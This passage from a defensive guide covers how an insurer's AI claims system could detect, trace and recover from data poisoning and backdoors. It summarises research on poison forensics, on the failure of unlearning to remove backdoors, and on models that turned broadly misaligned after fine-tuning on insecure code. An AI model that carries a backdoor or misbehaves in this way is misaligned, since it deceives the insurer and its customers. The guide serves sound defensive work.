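The insurer can also run a fixed set of reference cases every night, such as 200 old claims whose correct answers staff have confirmed. The set should include manipulated claims that the system has always refused. People who can change the model should not have access to the set, since they could train a corrupted model to answer those cases correctly.

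### Telling corruption from drift

Drift is a change in the data or in the right answers that happens without an attack. For example, the insurer may receive more claims for burst pipes after a cold winter, and higher repair prices may make old decisions a poor guide to new ones. ETSI mentions both drift and data poisoning as causes of unexpected behaviour, but gives no method for telling them apart.

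The reference cases help because the documents in them stay the same:

| Answers to reference cases | Results on live claims | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | Drift, a new kind of fraud, or crafted inputs |
| Changed without an approved release | Changed or unchanged | Tampering with the model, instructions or server; an unrecorded update; changed documents that the system looks up |
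| Changed after an approved release | Changed or unchanged | New training data or code, corrupted or simply worse |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No problem, or an attack too small or specific to show up |

The second row calls for the fastest response. The same model with the same instructions should give the same answers every night, apart from small differences caused by random word choices or hardware. The insurer can measure this normal variation during the first few weeks. A larger change could still come from a legitimate software update, but the log of changes should then include it.

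Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that a single wrong answer can result from poisoning, evasion or an inaccurate model. To narrow down the cause, the insurer can run the suspicious claim through the previous approved version too. If only the new version approves the claim, the latest training run is a good place to look. If both versions approve it, the cause is probably an older weakness or an input that fools both models.

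These comparisons sometimes cannot identify the cause. A backdoor may not affect the reference cases unless one of them happens to contain its signal, and a scan of the model may miss it. A claims handler who deliberately mislabels records can leave the same data as one who is careless, so investigators would have to look for evidence of intent in bank records, access logs and interviews.

Slow corruption can also look like drift. If an attacker shifts the model slightly at each monthly retraining, comparing each version with the previous one may reveal nothing unusual. The insurer should also compare the current model with one from a year ago. That makes a gradual change easier to see, but staff still have to find out whether it came from real changes in the world or from tampering with the data.

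### Containing the damage and restoring a good version

The insurer does not need to know the cause before it responds. ETSI requires a plan for managing incidents as well as one for recovery. A sensible order is:

1. Contain the damage.
2. Restore a known good state.
3. Trace the source.
4. Retrain or repair the model.
5. Test the system again.
6. Inform everyone affected.

Urgent warnings should go out earlier, for instance if customers can still prevent a loss.

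To contain the damage, the insurer can stop automatic payments and send every claim to staff. At ten minutes each, the 500 claims that the system normally pays would take about 83 hours a day, the work of 11 full-time employees. If the payment program is still trustworthy, the insurer could instead cap automatic payments temporarily at £50,000 a day, which would leave staff fewer claims to handle and limit the loss.

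Staff should copy a machine's logs, model file and settings before anyone resets it, because the reset may destroy evidence. They should also replace any keys that an intruder could have copied.

Staff should restore the instructions and code along with the model, since an old model may not work properly with new instructions. The latest backup may already contain the corruption. If a handler began altering claims in March and the insurer finds out in October, it needs a copy from before March, which it won't have if it deletes backups after six months.

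An older model may also have flaws that the developers have since fixed. The insurer's loading process will reject it until two employees approve it again, which could cause a long delay if employees first learn about this rule during an attack.

### Tracing poisoned data

If investigators already suspect a particular handler or web page, the easiest way to trace bad data is to use the provenance records. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all", so they need to keep these records from the start.

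Investigators who have no suspect can work backwards from a model's wrong answer to the training examples that caused it. Shan and colleagues group training examples by their effect on the model and repeatedly rule out groups that do not seem responsible for the error. In tests with six kinds of poisoning attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98.4% of the examples their method identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of all the poisoned examples.

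If the method performed at those rates on the insurer's 200,000 past claims, 250 of them false, it would find 242 false claims, miss eight and wrongly flag about four honest ones. Investigators should check the flagged claims before accusing anyone. The method also requires the complete training data and the exact input that exposed the attack, which is another reason not to delete logs too soon.

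An older technique estimates the influence of each training example separately. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, it found less than 69% of the poisoned examples, and less than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Poisoning usually works through many examples together, so each one may appear to have little effect.

Results for language models depend heavily on the kind of data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that tracing behaviour through the model's internal representations found backdoor examples with nearly 100% precision when they made up 5% of a set of 5,000. Methods that compared training gradients did badly on the same task because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

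However, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made a gradient method fast enough for much larger datasets, processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. To test whether it could identify harmful training data, they used two models that had learned to behave badly in general conversation after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar secure ones. The method scored a random insecure example higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for the other, compared with 50% by chance.

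Even if the method matched its better result on a dataset of 939,343 mostly harmless examples, an average bad example would rank below about 127,000 harmless ones, so developers would still have a lot to read. The ranking could help them decide which examples to inspect or leave out, but it would be poor evidence against a particular contributor.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents a method for code-completion models that doesn't use gradients. A language model compares a description of the unsafe behaviour with possible training examples to find ones that do the same thing. This may work better for code with a recognisable flaw than for a false insurance claim that looks like any other.

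Corruption is harder to investigate in shared training because the coordinator does not have the participants' data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying dishonest participants after an attack. If the insurer trained a model with its competitors, they would need to agree in advance who keeps the records for such an investigation.

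### Retraining and machine unlearning

Once investigators have found the bad claims, the insurer can remove them and repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy of its original model. This is usually the best repair when the dataset is small. Retraining a very large model from scratch may cost too much, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the effect of selected examples from an existing model with less computation.

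*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. The conditions were generous, since each method received all the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation spent on the original training. No method consistently matched retraining without the poisoned examples.

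One attack was meant to lower the image classifier's general accuracy. The researchers poisoned 1,250 of its 50,000 training pictures and compared several repairs:

| Treatment of the poisoned model | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| No repair | 69.6% |
| Continue training on clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new "student" version from the old model | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
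| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the poisoned pictures | 10.0%, the same as guessing |
| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training came close to full retraining here, but it typically failed to remove attacks on particular pictures, even when the model's general accuracy remained good. An owner who checked only accuracy could therefore put a corrupted model back into service. A standard privacy test for unlearning was also misleading, because most methods did well on it even though a more sensitive test still found traces of the poison.

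Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones, so reversing their effect takes more training. They also suggest that the poison moves the model in directions that clean examples hardly affect. Experiments on simpler models supported both ideas. The second idea would help explain why backdoors can fade slowly when a model trains on clean text.

Later work has found similar limits. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data and still found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes how gradient ascent can appear to remove a backdoor when it has not. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the attacker's chosen answer, which raises the probability of other answers.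 The backdoor's signal may then cause a different mistake.

To avoid this, Chapagain and colleagues train the model to respond the same way with and without the signal. Their method requires the defender to know or reconstruct the signal, and they do not claim that it is guaranteed to work for every signal. Whichever repair method the insurer chooses, testers should check afterwards whether the signal changes the model's answer at all, because the original attack may have stopped working while the backdoor remains.

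Owners often find only part of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining still failed, because the remaining 20% were enough to bring the problem back.

One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better on a simple backdoor, removing it when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poison. The method weakens the parts of a model that matter most to the bad examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) adapted it in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But Pawelczyk and colleagues also included the original version among the eight methods they tested, so its success against one simple backdoor does not make it dependable against other attacks.

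The insurer can partly avoid the problem of missing examples by removing everything from a bad source. Suppose a handler corrupted 400 claims and investigators have found 320. If the insurer removes all 8,000 claims that the handler edited, it loses 4% of its 200,000 records but also removes the 80 corrupted claims that nobody found. This works only if the insurer knows who edited each record.

Sometimes the original training data no longer exist. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose collecting a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption and briefly training the model on them. If this changes the model's weights from θ to θ′, the repaired weights are

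θ − α(θ′ − θ),

where α controls how much of the change to subtract. The idea is to push the model away from the corruption by reversing a change that made it worse. It relies on the owner guessing correctly what kind of corruption occurred. If the insurer found a problem in its downloaded model, replacing the model would be safer.

### Testing the repair and informing people

Before automatic payments resume, the repaired system should pass all six tests and resist the attack that caused the incident. The testers should also try variations of that attack, because in the Go study, programs that had learned to beat a known attack often lost to a slightly different one.

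The insurer then has to find the people harmed by earlier decisions. If the corrupted model ran for 30 days, it handled about 60,000 claims. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 10,000 hours. The insurer could instead run all the claims through the restored version and have staff review those where its answer differs from the original one. If 1% differed, the review would take about 100 hours. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would help find mistakes that both versions made.

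ETSI recommends supporting users and other affected people during and after an incident, and agreeing on the procedure in contracts with users. Customers whose valid claims the system refused need a new decision and an explanation. If the problem came from the downloaded model, the insurer should also tell the model's supplier, whose other customers may be using the same file.

### A recovery requirement for the insurer

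The insurer can test its recovery plan before it needs it:

If a claims handler has altered 200 past claims over the previous year, the changes must stop affecting automatic payments within 15 minutes of staff receiving a report of a wrong payment. Once a year, testers who did not write the recovery plan alter 200 marked claims in a copy of the system, train a model on them and report one wrong payment to the staff on duty. The insurer passes if staff stop automatic payments within 15 minutes, restore a version from before the changes within one working day, and identify all 200 claims and every model trained on them within five working days. If the insurer fails, no new model goes into service until it passes a repeat of the exercise.

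The insurer can realistically aim to find all 200 claims only if it keeps a record of every edit. With the recall that Shan and colleagues reported, a statistical search would miss about six. Staff should not know the date of the exercise, and testers should sometimes hold it at a weekend, when the person with authority to stop payments may be away.
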